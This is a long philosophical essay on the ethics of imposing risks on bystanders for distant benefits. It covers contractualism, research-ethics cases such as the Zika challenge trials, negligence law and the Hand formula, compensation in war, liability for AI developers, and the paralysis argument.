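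It also makes ordinary risks harder to justify. If the additive kills people because of a rare gene they already carry, about eight residents are doomed as soon as the city decides to use it, which makes the additive much more like the tunnel. Many risks from pollution and medicine may work this way. Whether the city may use the additive would then depend on biology that nobody has worked out yet. Rüger also doubts that any events are truly random, and Frick himself denies that the distinction matters morally.

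The *ex post* view also has trouble with small probabilities. As Zameska describes it, the view requires us to consider the full value of an outcome regardless of how probable it is. The gas cloud would then be as hard to justify as an act certain to kill everybody, and driving to the shops would be impermissible because it might kill a child. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that genuinely non-aggregative contractualist principles work only for a few odd cases and would forbid all action if they applied to ordinary risky conduct. Michael Huemer raises the same difficulty for absolute moral rules in general.

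It would be odd if the additive were permissible just because there is about one chance in 3,000 that nobody will die. So it seems we can't avoid the problem by counting a death in full only if the act is certain to cause one. Steuwer makes the same point with a coin that harms one person if it lands heads and another if it lands tails. A slight chance that the coin will land on its edge and harm nobody should not change our judgment.

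The other option is to discount each victim's complaint by the chance that there will be a victim. This gives a sensible result in the additive case, but the gas cloud case then involves 8 million people with one-in-a-million complaints. If we ignore these complaints, we treat eight expected deaths in the gas cloud case as trivial while taking eight in the additive case seriously. The alternative is to add them up, but Steuwer asks why we may not then add up the annoyance of the football viewers too.

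A defender can answer that even a tiny risk of death is different in kind from missing part of a match. Steuwer replies that an *ex ante* contractualist could say the same about the additive, and the two views would then agree about it. He also thinks the answer gives tiny risks too much weight. Suppose we can save only one of two dying people, and saving one of them requires an ambulance that would slightly endanger other road users. If every risk of death were a serious matter, we would have to let that person die to avoid that slight risk.

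In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people end up suffering and the risks they have to live with. Scanlon first held the *ex post* view but later gave it up, crediting an early version of Frick's article.

### Why a riskier killing may be a graver wrong

Lazar asks how we should judge a risky act after it has killed someone. In his main example, a demolition worker called Allie blows up a building and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside. In one version, she has good evidence that the building is empty and puts the chance that someone is inside at 1%. In the other, she hears a voice, which might be a television, and puts the chance at 80%. Lazar thinks Allie does Bruce a graver wrong in the second version. Many people would say instead that she does him the same wrong in both versions but is more to blame in the second.

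Lazar gives two reasons. The first is that a riskier killing shows more disrespect. When Allie accepts an 80% chance of killing somebody to get the profit from the site, she treats an innocent life as worth no more than 1.25 times that profit. At a 1% chance, she might still value a life at up to 100 times the profit. The second is that she makes Bruce less *secure*. She shows that she would go ahead in a much wider range of situations, so his safety depends more on luck. He believes that people have an interest in security apart from the peace of mind it brings.

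Lazar argues that all this shows more than how bad Allie is, because Bruce's complaint about what she did doesn't depend on her being to blame. If somebody had secretly given her a drug that made her reckless, she might not be to blame at all, but Bruce would still have the same complaint.

Lazar thinks the seriousness of the wrong depends on the chance of killing *an* innocent person, not the chance of killing Bruce in particular, though he says his view isn't settled. Allie would wrong Bruce just as much if ten people were equally likely to be the one inside. This counts against the idea that spreading a risk over a whole city makes each death a minor matter. The additive is almost certain to kill somebody, so its victims have nearly the same complaint as the people in the tunnel. More strangely, if the plant's gas cloud did kill all 8 million residents, each of them would have a *weaker*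 complaint than each of the additive's eight victims, because the cloud was so unlikely to kill anyone.

Lazar's account also implies that relying on a remote chance of a good makes the disrespect worse, unless the good is large enough to make up for the odds. Suppose demolishing the building had only a 1% chance of producing the profit. By accepting an 80% chance of killing somebody, Allie would then treat an innocent life as worth at most an eightieth of that profit. Delaying the good does not make the disrespect worse. Even when a great good justifies a killing, Lazar thinks the victim suffers a graver wrong if the killing was riskier, so a larger good is needed to justify it.

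### Whether the people at risk share in the good

Frick's argument for Vaccine 2 works because the children who run the risk are the same children who stand to benefit. Hansson bases his account of acceptable risk on a similar idea. He proposes that everyone has a *prima facie* right not to be exposed to risk, which others may override if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Drivers endanger each other, for example, but nearly all of them are better off with roads than without.

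Both conditions matter. If a city put all its incinerators in one district, that district's residents might still be better off than in a city with no waste disposal, but the system would not be equitable.

The additive passes or fails Hansson's test depending on who the 40 people are:

| The 40 people it saves | Effect on each resident's risk of death | Works to the residents' advantage? |
|---|---|---|
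| Residents, this year | Falls by 4 in a million | Yes |
| Residents, in 20 years | Rises by 1 in a million now, falls by about 5 in a million later | Yes, for most |
| Foreigners, this year | Rises by 1 in a million | No |
| People not yet born | Rises by 1 in a million | No |

On this account, a benefit to later generations does not justify the risk, and neither does an equally large benefit to people abroad this year. A benefit that comes in 20 years can justify it, although elderly residents who will not live to receive it have some reason to object. Delay matters only because it can prevent the people who run the risk from receiving the benefit.

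This changes the software case. Suppose a million people depend on the hospitals and water plants. Publishing the tool raises each person's risk of death by 10 in a million, and the repairs lower it by 30 in a million. Everyone is safer on balance, so the repairs alone could justify publication. The earlier demand for five lives saved for each death was meant for cases where some people die for the benefit of others. Nobody here is in that position if we judge by each person's prospects, although an *ex post* contractualist would point out that ten people will still die who would otherwise have lived.

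The directors would need to show that everybody benefits. Suppose that 200,000 of the million live in poor towns whose hospitals have no technicians to make the repairs, and that criminals therefore attack only those towns. Each person there faces an additional risk of 50 in a million and gets nothing from the repairs. The medical research doesn't make up for this. If the 100 lives it is expected to save are spread evenly over a country of 50 million, it lowers each person's risk by two in a million, 20 years from now. Residents of the poor towns would be right to object, even though publication saves more people than it kills.

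### Building for later generations

If a risk must always benefit the people exposed to it, much public investment looks impermissible. Suppose a city wants to build a sea wall. During construction, lorries carrying stone will kill two residents on average. The wall will save 5,000 people, but only when the sea threatens the city a century from now. Almost none of the people the lorries put at risk will live long enough to benefit. On a strict reading of Hansson's condition, today's residents could block the wall, and so could each later generation until the sea arrived.

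Hansson's condition applies to a *system* of risk-taking, so his defenders may judge the practice of building for the future rather than each wall separately. Today's residents drink from reservoirs and travel through tunnels that earlier people ran risks to build. Over a lifetime, almost everyone gains more from such a practice than they lose by it. This reply has merit, but the residents would keep their reservoirs and tunnels even if they refused to build the wall, so building it is not to their advantage. Refusing does seem unfair, because they would be taking the benefits of the practice without accepting its risks, but then the reply depends more on fairness than on advantage.

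An appeal to the practice of publishing security research needs some limit, just as the commander's appeal to "the attack as a whole" does. Without rules about which tools to publish and how to protect people in the meantime, almost any release could count as part of that practice.

The case for the sea wall is simpler on the *ex ante* view, which doesn't require the people at risk to gain anything. Each resident today faces a one-in-4-million chance that a lorry will kill him. If the city is the same size in a century, each resident will then face a risk of about one in 1,600 without the wall. The future resident's complaint is 2,500 times stronger, so the city should build the wall.

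That answer depends on the good being concentrated. If the same 5,000 lives were scattered over 20 billion future people, each would gain a one-in-4-million chance of survival, which is no more than today's residents lose. A similar tension arises in public health, where advice that slightly reduces the risk to a large population can save more lives than treating the few people in most danger. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, argues that *ex ante* contractualism fits our judgments in many such cases, but may not fit all of them. It seems not to fit the scattered version of the sea wall. Five thousand people would still drown without the wall, and it is hard to see why they should matter less because so many others were also at risk.

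### Consent when millions of people are exposed

Unlike a surgeon with one patient, a city of 8 million cannot get consent from everyone affected before it treats the water. If each resident had a veto, a single refusal would stop the treatment. Researchers face a smaller version of this problem with people who live near a trial but aren't part of it.

Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Standards of Risk in War and Civil Life*, argues that three things each reduce the weight of a harm that results from a risk:

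- The victim consented to the risk.
- The risk improved the victim's prospects.
- The victim was imposing a similar risk on others.

Bazargan-Forward compares two policies. One will probably kill 100 people over ten years, but everyone exposed to the risk has consented and expects to benefit. The other will probably kill only 75, because it shifts the risk to people who have not consented and will not benefit. He thinks the first policy is arguably better. If so, the death of a person who consented and expected to benefit counts less than three quarters as much as the death of a person who did neither.

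In a democracy, voting can take the place of individual consent. On the theory Bazargan-Forward describes, people who vote in a fair referendum consent to the result even if their side loses, and so do people who choose not to vote. Elected officials who act within their authority preserve that consent. He admits that real democracies often put the most risk on people with the least political power, which makes it doubtful that they have consented.

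Even without consent, it matters whether the victims stood to benefit. Bazargan-Forward argues that if we had to override somebody's wishes, it would be better to stop a smoker from smoking than to stop somebody else from exercising. Both would have a complaint, but the smoker would at least be healthier. A government that exposes people to a risk without asking them therefore wrongs them less if the risk is beneficial than if it only makes them worse off.

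The software company can claim very little of this. Nobody elected its directors, and many of the patients may live in other countries. The patients aren't publishing dangerous tools of their own, so the company can't appeal to reciprocity either. Its only remaining justification is the benefit from the repairs, which reaches only the people whose hospitals make them. The lack of consent is more serious in the medical research case, because somebody who will never need the treatment has no reason of her own to accept the danger.

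Compensation is another possible substitute. The company could set up a fund for the victims' families, but *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that *ex ante* contractualists have trouble explaining what society owes to the victims of useful but risky activities. On their view, the victims' complaint was always small, because their prospects were good when the risk was imposed. Compensation is also hard to arrange when the victims can't be identified. Hansson imagines a chemical that raises the rate of lung cancer among 1,000 people from 10% to 10.5%. It causes about five extra cancers, but nobody can tell which patients it made ill, and the increase is too small to distinguish from chance. Similarly, if deaths from the additive looked like ordinary heart attacks, the city would not know that it owed anyone an apology.

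### Moving the bombs

In 1944, British intelligence fed Germany false reports about where its flying bombs were landing, hoping that later bombs would fall short of crowded central London. These would then land on suburbs to the south. Burri (2015), in *A Rights-Based Perspective on Permissible Harm*, uses the case to ask when a government may expose some of its people to more risk to reduce the risk to others. She treats it as a possible exception to the rule against harming innocent people without their consent.

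The real numbers are uncertain, so the ones here are invented. Two million people live in the centre and one million in the suburbs.

| | Risk without the deception | Risk with it | Deaths without it | Deaths with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 100 in 100,000 | 25 in 100,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Suburbs | 20 in 100,000 | 100 in 100,000 | 200 | 1,000 |

The government's deception would save 1,500 people in the centre and cause 800 deaths in the suburbs, a net saving of 700 lives. But each person in the suburbs loses slightly more safety than each person in the centre gains, 80 in 100,000 against 75, so a strict comparison of individual prospects counts against the deception. The five-to-one ratio also counts against it, since it saves fewer than two people for each one who dies. However, the government is only redirecting an existing threat, like Foot's tram driver, so reducing the number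 of deaths may be enough to justify it.

The government could not ask the suburbs for their consent, because the plan would fail if the Germans heard about it. It could argue that everyone would have agreed to such a policy before the war, when people did not know where the bombs would fall. The plan lowers the average risk across both areas from about 73 in 100,000 to 50. The government's argument is fair if it would have moved the bombs the other way had the suburbs been more crowded, but it is poor if the danger always goes to the districts with the least influence, because people there would never benefit.

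## How do research ethics and accident law treat risks to bystanders?

Research committees and courts hearing accident cases routinely weigh risks to bystanders. A committee may have to decide whether an experiment can endanger people nearby for the sake of knowledge that may not be useful for years, if ever. A court may have to decide whether a builder took enough care to protect passers-by who will never use the building. Some research ethics standards are far stricter than any in accident law.

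### The Zika trials

In 2016, two US government institutes received a proposal to infect volunteers with the Zika virus for vaccine research. Such a study, called a *challenge trial*, can answer some questions faster than one that waits for people to catch the disease naturally. Most adults with Zika have mild symptoms or none, but the virus can severely damage a fetus's brain. In a US registry of infected pregnant women, about 6% of the pregnancies led to birth defects, and the rate was 11% when the infection came in the first trimester.

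The institutes set up an independent panel, which concluded that a trial could be ethical in principle, but not yet (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2017, *Ethical Considerations for Zika Virus Human Challenge Trials*). The panel thought that greater benefits to society could justify greater risks to volunteers, up to a limit. But a volunteer might pass the virus to a sexual partner who was or became pregnant, or to a mosquito that then bit a neighbour. The panel held that risks to these third parties are "only reasonable if they can be reduced to near-zero".

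The panel's main reason was that third parties generally cannot know about the risk, protect themselves from it or consent to it. The panel also worried about public trust, because vaccine research eventually needs large numbers of healthy volunteers. Malaria and dengue trials can already meet the standard by isolating volunteers until they test negative. Zika was harder because nobody knew how long people stayed infectious. One woman caught it from her partner at least 34 days after his infection, but most challenge trials confine volunteers for no more than ten days. The panel suggested enrolling only women, which would avoid transmission through semen and let researchers guard against pregnancy directly.

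The panel also doubted that the trial would do enough good. It considered how distant the good was, giving more credit to research programmes with a record of improving health than to those that rarely do so or take a long time. It also asked whether the results would change vaccine makers' plans. The panel thought the case for a trial would be strongest if the epidemic faded and left too few natural infections to test a vaccine.

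Healio's *Researchers infect women with Zika virus to help find a vaccine* (2023) describes the first completed Zika challenge trial, which enrolled only women. According to Health Business, the participants were not pregnant or breastfeeding and stayed in a research centre as inpatients. Anna Durbin of Johns Hopkins University, who led the study, said that with so few current cases, deliberate infection was the only way to test vaccines before the next outbreak. The South China Morning Post reported that US regulators and the World Health Organization judged the method safe and scientifically important. The researchers have since begun to study infections in men, which brings back the risk of transmission through semen.

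By the time of the later trial, the benefits had grown and the researchers had also found a way to contain the risk, so that trial doesn't show whether larger benefits alone would have persuaded the panel to accept more danger to bystanders. The panel's report suggests they would not have. But a summary from The Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, is less strict and seems to weigh risks against benefits in the ordinary way. According to the summary, it was unclear that the trial would speed up a vaccine enough to justify the risk to participants *and* bystanders.

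### Near-zero risks and ordinary risks

"Near-zero" could describe each person's risk or the chance that anyone is harmed. The chemical that the city put in its drinking water gave each resident a one-in-a-million chance of death, which is near zero, but it was almost certain to kill someone. The Zika panel wanted researchers to show that the risks to third parties were unlikely to be realized, which suggests it meant the second. On that reading, the chemical would fail the test and the old treatment plant, with its tiny chance of killing the whole city, would pass.

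A different standard lets researchers expose people without their consent to risks like those of ordinary life. In *A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life*, Binik (2017) defends this standard for children in research that offers them no medical benefit, arguing that the risks of daily life are part of a reasonable trade-off between safety and our ability to pursue meaningful lives. Her argument transfers only partly to bystanders, because a person who crosses a road benefits from taking that risk but may get nothing from the laboratory next door.

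The standard also depends on which ordinary risk we use as the benchmark. An American's usual chance of catching malaria is roughly 15 in a million. A malaria trial that exposed its neighbours to a further 20 in a million would need their consent if that were the benchmark, but not if the benchmark were the risk of being hurt in traffic.

Neither standard depends on the trial's potential benefits. Suppose 50,000 people live near the malaria trial, so that it would infect one of them on average. With malaria as the benchmark, the researchers need everyone's consent whether they hope to settle a minor question or to bring forward a vaccine that would save 10,000 children. *Bystanders, risks, and consent* criticises very low limits for this reason, and argues that the permissible risk should rise with the potential benefits.

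A fixed limit on risk applies equally to near and distant goods. Under such a limit, the vaccine could not justify the extra risk even if it would save the children next week. So people who favour a fixed limit need not accept any special rule about distance.

### Why volunteers must consent and bystanders may not have to

Researchers need a volunteer's consent to infect her, but they might not need her neighbour's consent to endanger him. Walen (2020), in *Using, risking, and consent*, explains this by the difference between harming people as a means and harming them as a side effect. A challenge trial uses its volunteers as a means because it cannot work unless they catch the disease, whereas any harm to a neighbour is a side effect. Walen concludes that researchers can more often do without consent from bystanders than from subjects who face similarly substantial risks. *Bystanders, risks,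 and consent* uses the same distinction, and adds that we may sometimes expose a person to a significant risk of serious harm for other people's sake without asking her.

US research rules are also permissive. According to *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, they set no specific limit on risks to nonparticipants and do not require their consent. The article cites Holly Fernandez Lynch, a member of the Zika panel, who finds this hard to reconcile with the equal moral standing of participants and bystanders.

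The distinction explains why consent matters so much for volunteers, but not how much danger a bystander has to accept. In Foot's hospital case, the patient whom the fumes would kill is also of no use to the doctors, but Foot still thought they should not make the gas. A bystander also lacks the chance to leave, which every volunteer has.

According to *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries*, strictly isolating volunteers can bring third-party risks close to zero but places significant burdens on them. Putting the burden on volunteers seems fair, since they agreed to take part and bystanders didn't.

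### Making a pathogen more dangerous

Isolation is less reassuring when the experiment creates the danger. Virologists sometimes alter a virus to learn which mutations would help it spread. The results may help health agencies recognise a threatening strain or help vaccine makers start work earlier. But if the altered virus escapes, it may reach people on every continent.

Suppose an experiment has a one-in-100,000 chance of starting a pandemic that would kill 10 million people, or 100 expected deaths. Averaged over 8 billion people, that is a one-in-80-million risk of death for each person, far below the risks of ordinary life. The chance that anyone will die is also tiny. Both standards for trials would probably allow the experiment, though it is much more dangerous than a trial that might give one neighbour malaria.

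Suppose the experiment is expected to save 1,000 lives through better vaccines. A safer study using only harmless fragments of the virus would produce most of the same findings.

| | Expected lives saved | Expected deaths | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered virus | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| Harmless fragments | 800 | 0 | 800 |

Choosing the altered virus over the fragments saves 200 more people but causes 100 deaths. That is better on a plain count, but it saves only two people for each death, well short of five to one. Defenders of the dangerous experiment therefore cannot rely on its total benefits, because they could get most of those benefits without risking a pandemic.

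The Zika panel also compared challenge trials with less risky alternatives, and wanted a trial to be the best way of answering an important question. It thought that requiring a trial to be the *only* way was too strict when a vaccine was urgently needed, and that requiring it merely to be a rational way was too lax.

This also limits any general appeal to scientific progress. Virology has saved a great many people, but the benefit of a particular experiment is only what it adds to the knowledge that safer work would produce. Even that added knowledge saves nobody unless health agencies watch for the mutations and manufacturers use the findings. Scientists who want to do the experiment are not the best judges of how likely this is. According to the University of Washington's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability*, Shah and her co-authors later proposed that funding agencies send certain studies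 to a special group of reviewers, who would publish their opinion. Two features would trigger the review: substantial risk to bystanders who cannot protect themselves, and contentious risk combined with "highly contingent social value", which many distant goods have.

### The negligence formula

Waisman writes in *Reasonable Precaution for the Individual* that negligence law rests on the idea that imposing risks on others is an acceptable and unavoidable part of social life, provided that people take reasonable precautions. People don't expect a building site, for example, to reduce its risks to near zero.

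The best-known account of "reasonable" is a formula named after the American judge Learned Hand. Simons (2008), in *Tort Negligence, Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Tradeoffs*, sets it out. A person must take a precaution if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the injury it would prevent, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case in which a court found that a tugboat's owner had breached his duty of care by sending it out without a working radio receiver, though this was common practice. The court based its decision on the cost of a receiver compared with the value of the lost cargo. To use invented figures, suppose storm warnings would prevent a 1% yearly chance of losing a $50,000 cargo, an expected loss of $500 a year. The owner must then buy a receiver that costs $100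 a year, but would not have to buy one that costs $600.

The formula can include distant goods, because Simons counts the benefits that a precaution would sacrifice as part of its burden, *B*. In the software case, one available precaution is not to publish the tool, which would sacrifice the lives that the repairs and the research would save. Under the simple formula, as under the utilitarian's plain sum, the company may therefore publish, and the benefits need not exceed the harms by any particular margin.

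Critics find this unfair because the person who creates a risk often keeps the benefit while somebody else suffers the injury. The legal theorist Ernest Weinrib compares refusing to reduce such risks to treating the world as "the dumping ground for one's harmful effects". On this objection, the company cannot justify the harm just by showing that its gains exceed the patients' losses, because the patients never agreed to bear those losses.

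Adding up costs can also lead to strange advice. Simons asks whether a bus driver may go faster when she has only one passenger, since a crash would injure fewer people. Most of us would say the one passenger is entitled to as much care as anyone on a full bus. Richard Posner, a judge who defended an economic theory of accident law, conceded that his view implied that people may drive faster in poor neighbourhoods, where victims have lower incomes and accidents therefore cost less.

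Jurors seem to dislike cost-benefit analysis itself. Simons reports research by Kip Viscusi in which mock jurors considered companies that had decided against a safety measure. They were much more likely to punish a company that had studied the costs and benefits, even when the figures supported its decision, than one that had made the wrong choice without a study. This is worrying because it gives companies a reason not to find out how many people they might kill. The jurors may have been objecting to the price put on a life rather than to weighing costs against benefits.

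### Fried's reply

Fried (2012), in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*, doubts that critics of weighing costs against benefits have an alternative. Their usual rule is that conduct is wrong if it seriously harms others and breaches a duty of care towards them. The harm condition cannot separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, because every dangerous activity eventually harms somebody. For example, a careful lorry driver and a reckless one may each kill a pedestrian. The duty condition could separate them, but only if we know how much care the duty requires. Fried finds that the critics either don't specify this or give an answer that appears to weigh costs and benefits in different terms.

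Fried's argument is strong against anyone who refuses to make trade-offs, but weaker against people who want to make them on different terms. She counts a method as cost-benefit analysis even if it gives extra weight to a fair distribution, so a rule that requires five lives saved for each death may well qualify. Simons defends methods of this kind. He would consider how a risk is distributed as well as how large it is, and thinks the Hand formula is flexible enough to allow this. Elsewhere, he describes the result as a "pluralistic balancing approach".

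The near-zero standard is a partial counterexample to Fried, because it is a workable rule for risky conduct that does not weigh total benefits against total harms. It works because challenge trials are few and researchers can usually isolate the volunteers, but nobody could apply it to driving lorries. The reasons for it are also partly practical, since the Zika panel feared that one badly contained infection would frighten people away from later vaccine trials.

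Fried also criticizes her opponents for treating two questions as one: whether we would want to stop an activity if we could, and who should bear the loss once it has hurt someone. The difference is easy to miss in negligence law, because people usually have to pay only if they should have behaved otherwise. But a society could permit an activity and still make whoever profits from it pay the victims.

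### Paying the people one harms

Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Compensation & Proportionality in War*, argues that armies may owe compensation to civilians they harm, even when they fight justly. In his example, a dozen people in the path of a trolley throw a rock at a switch, diverting the trolley onto a track where it severs a woman's arm. Saving twelve lives justifies this, but she can still demand compensation from them. He thinks civilians whom a just war harms proportionately can demand it too. The unjust aggressor has the first duty to pay them. If it can't or won't, the duty passes to the side that did the harm and benefited from it.

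The United States has made "condolence payments" to some civilians since the Korean War, while saying that it was not admitting responsibility. One stated purpose was to keep local support, so civilians usually got nothing where there were few American troops, such as in Raqqa, Syria.

Bazargan-Forward thinks a promised payment can help make a harm proportionate. Breaking one person's arm as a side effect of saving two others from broken arms is presumably wrong. If we will also pay her $200,000, she suffers less overall, and the act might become permissible. The payment comes later and depends on somebody's choice, but he would count it like any other equally likely future benefit. This is an argument against excluding goods merely because they are delayed or depend on someone's choice, although the benefit here goes to the victim herself.

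Even generous payment cannot cancel the whole harm. A woman whose arm was broken might have been just as happy with the injury and the money as with neither, but she had a right to make that choice herself. Some losses also have no price. "I don't want to sell my son," a father in Peshawar told an interviewer after his son had died in a drone attack.

The software company could promise money to the families of the ten people its tool will kill. At five to one, the repairs justify only six of those deaths, so the payments would have to make up for the other four. Money may keep a widow in her home, but it can't compensate the person who died, who bears most of the harm.

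If the company promised to pay and then refused, the refusal would clearly be wrong, but it is less clear whether it would make the release itself wrong. Bazargan-Forward (2026), in *Compensation and Necessity in War*, argues that refusing to pay can make a military strike wrong. Attacking and then paying does less harm than attacking and not paying, so a strike by an army that could pay but refuses violates the requirement of necessity. He compares the strike to a restaurant meal, which is permissible only if the diner pays afterwards. One might answer that the strike was permissible and only the refusal was wrong. Either way, an army that already expects to refuse cannot justify the attack by promising to pay.

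### When nobody could pay

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants AI developers to pay for the risks they create for outsiders. In the podcast interview AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he explains that a developer and its customers have too little reason to avoid harming other people. Having to pay for those harms would give the developer a reason to take the right precautions, even ones that regulators haven't thought of.

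Liability gives a company a financial incentive, but it doesn't settle whether the company's actions are permissible. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so full liability for ten deaths would cost the software company about $100 million. If it expected to earn $150 million from the tool, it would still gain by publishing, even if the repairs and the research saved nobody. On the other hand, it could seldom charge patients for a treatment that arrives in 20 years, so it would tend to ignore that benefit. If it expected to earn only $50 million, it would lose by publishing, however many people the research might save.

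Ordinary damages also fail when the harm is too large. Weil believes insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, which covers 1,000 deaths at $10 million each. He would therefore let courts add *punitive damages* in smaller cases, charging a developer for the catastrophe it risked but did not cause. He imagines an accident showing that a system had one chance in 10,000 of killing a million people and one in a million of ending humanity. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, those risks amount to 100 plus 8,000 expected deaths, or $81 billion. The developer would have to pay at least this much in the smaller cases, and few developers could. Current American law would also be an obstacle, since it generally reserves punitive damages for malice or recklessness and limits their size relative to the ordinary award.

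These payments would discourage reckless releases, but most people exposed to the risk would get nothing because the money would go only to those who suffered the smaller accident.

Nuclear power has had a similar gap since 1957, when the Price-Anderson Act capped the industry's liability at the insurance available to it. Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap limits what operators must pay but not the harm an accident could do. They also note that operators remain liable for harm done by third parties if the operators' own security was inadequate, a rule that would offer the software company little protection.

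Bazargan-Forward describes a trolley case in which everyone who might owe compensation is destitute. On his account, compensation then plays no part in the calculation, and the failure to pay does not make the harm worse, because it is nobody's fault. A company that releases something dangerous with almost no money or insurance cannot claim that its failure to pay is nobody's fault, since it chose to take the risk without the means to pay. If the possible harm is too large for any company or state to cover, a promise to pay is worth very little to the people at risk, and the release has to be justified without it.

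## Would ignoring distant goods forbid ordinary life?

A rule against counting distant goods looks most attractive when a general or a company director appeals to them, but it would also apply to people who build roads, vaccinate children or drive to the shops. These activities sometimes kill bystanders too, and if the rule forbids them, most people will conclude that something is wrong with the rule.

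### A drive to the shops

*The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen 2019) begins with a trip to buy milk. The car slightly delays other traffic, so many people get home a moment later. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg. A single trip may not change any conception, but it has a real chance of doing so. If it does, the driver will have caused one person to exist instead of another.

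That person will delay other people in turn, and may also hurt someone. On the American figures MacAskill and Mogensen use, a motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and three in every 1,000 accidents are fatal, so each additional motorist has about a 1% chance of being in a fatal crash. Over many generations the trip may cause many deaths, but it may prevent just as many, because the people who were never born would have had crashes too.

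The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Nearly every act has many later effects, good and bad, that nobody can foresee.
2. We have no more reason to expect harms than benefits among these effects.
3. The reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing it.
4. They are also stronger than the reasons for giving people equally large benefits.
5. The reasons for benefiting people ourselves are no stronger than the reasons for letting them benefit in some other way.
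6. When we don't know what an act will lead to, we should weigh each possible outcome by its probability.
7. So the unforeseeable effects count against nearly every act, and they matter more than anything we can foresee.

The fifth step is needed because someone might try to restore the balance by giving extra weight to the good we do ourselves. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with a case in which you have the only vial of a drug and can either use it to save one person or let somebody else use it to save five. You should obviously hand it over, so doing good yourself does not have that kind of extra weight.

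The conclusion is that we should do as little as possible. Even saving a child's life would be wrong, because the child will go on to affect so many other people. MacAskill and Mogensen think this is absurd, so they challenge the premises about harm.

Suppose a trip to buy milk causes, on average, 100 deaths over the next few centuries and prevents 100 others. The table compares the trip with staying at home, which counts as zero, and leaves out the value of the milk.

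| How the effects count | Deaths caused | Deaths prevented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | −100 | +100 | 0 |
| Deaths caused count 1% more | −101 | +100 | −1 |
| Deaths caused count five times as much | −500 | +100 | −400 |
| Distant benefits count a tenth | −100 | +10 | −90 |
| Distant benefits count for nothing | −100 | 0 | −100 |

Even a 1% difference makes the trip as bad as killing someone for a pint of milk. The last two rows don't assume that harming is worse than helping. A rule that discounts or excludes distant benefits but counts distant harms in full leads to paralysis by itself. Excluding distant harms as well would bring the total back to zero, but then an army could ignore the children whom its unexploded bomblets will kill in 20 years.

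### Ways out, and what they cost

The philosopher James Lenman thinks that we should ordinarily ignore effects that even an ideally conscientious person could not foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen ask what "foresee" means here. If it means "know for certain", Lenman's view permits reckless endangerment. If an effect counts as foreseeable when its probability is above some fixed level, they offer a counterexample. You are about to press a button that will bring you a modest benefit, and its chance of killing one person is just below that level. Then you learn that it has the same chance of killing a million people. You should clearly think again, so the level has to fall as the stakes rise. Weighing outcomes by their probability already does this.

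Ignoring harms to people we cannot identify would be worse. The city that treated its water with a dangerous chemical could then disregard about eight deaths just because nobody could name the victims beforehand.

Another response is to limit which ways of causing harm count as doing harm. Quinn suggested excluding harms that are remote from what we do and more directly traceable to someone else's wrongdoing. MacAskill and Mogensen object with the case of an arms dealer who could sell weapons to a brutal dictator. If she refuses, a competitor will make the sale. She should still refuse, which is hard to explain unless supplying the weapons counts as harming the dictator's victims.

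Fiona Woollard's theory requires every link between the act and the harm to be of the right sort, and in a chain that runs for centuries some link probably won't be. In reply, MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a stage magician's box containing millions of unknown mechanisms. If you press the button on top, the machinery will run and a person in the front row will die. You will have killed her, even if no one knows how the machinery works.

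Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, still thinks that some limit of this kind is right. When a driver kills a pedestrian, the doctor who cured the driver's illness and the boss who wanted the pedestrian at work early have both contributed to the death. But the duty not to harm people gave neither of them a reason to act differently. It is hard to say what makes a harm close enough to count. A limit that clears the doctor might also clear a company whose tool criminals misuse, unless it depends on what each could foresee.

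Unruh's solution to the paralysis argument depends instead on each person's prospects, as does Frick's defence of the *ex ante* view. She argues in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023) that if an act doesn't raise anyone's risk of harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. For any person in the distant future, the trip to the shops is as likely to prevent an early death as to cause one. Driving and staying at home are therefore on a par as far as the distant future is concerned, so the driver may make the trip.

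MacAskill and Mogensen had already considered an appeal to people's prospects, and they answered it with a case from Kamm. A town is thinking of buying a computer-controlled ambulance that will not brake for a pedestrian if stopping would lead to the deaths of more than one patient on board. Everyone in the town is equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian, so the ambulance improves everyone's chances of survival. MacAskill and Mogensen think it would still be wrong to buy it.

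One possible answer draws on an example from Unruh's thesis, in which a woman releases more toxic waste into a river but reduces air pollution in the same area, so that the residents are no worse off overall. Unruh thinks the duty not to harm people still gives the woman a reason against doing this, because she makes the residents less safe in one respect and compensates them in another. The ambulance involves a similar trade-off, since it raises the risk of being run over and lowers the risk of dying on the way to hospital. The trip to the shops does not make anyone in the distant future less safe in any respect that we know of, so one could object to the ambulance without objecting to the trip.

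This reply covers only effects that nobody can foresee. The trip also slightly endangers pedestrians along the route. For those risks, Unruh relies on a separate, limited permission to impose risks through everyday behaviour.

We could also escape paralysis by denying that harming is worse than allowing harm or failing to help. But then it would be permissible for Foot's hospital to make its lethal gas, and for the software company to publish its tool to save just 11 people.

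MacAskill and Mogensen prefer to keep the premises and act for the sake of the distant future. Someone who works to prevent a catastrophic pandemic can weigh that long-term good against the long-term harms she may cause. They admit that this response is extraordinarily demanding, since the argument would permit little besides such work. It is also unavailable to anyone who defends excluding distant goods, since they give the long-term good no weight.

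Unruh's solution requires the smallest concession. Defenders of exclusion or discounting could similarly suspend their rule for good or bad effects that nobody can foresee. The paralysis argument would then not refute their position, but they would still have to deal with foreseeable harms.

### Absolute rules and small risks

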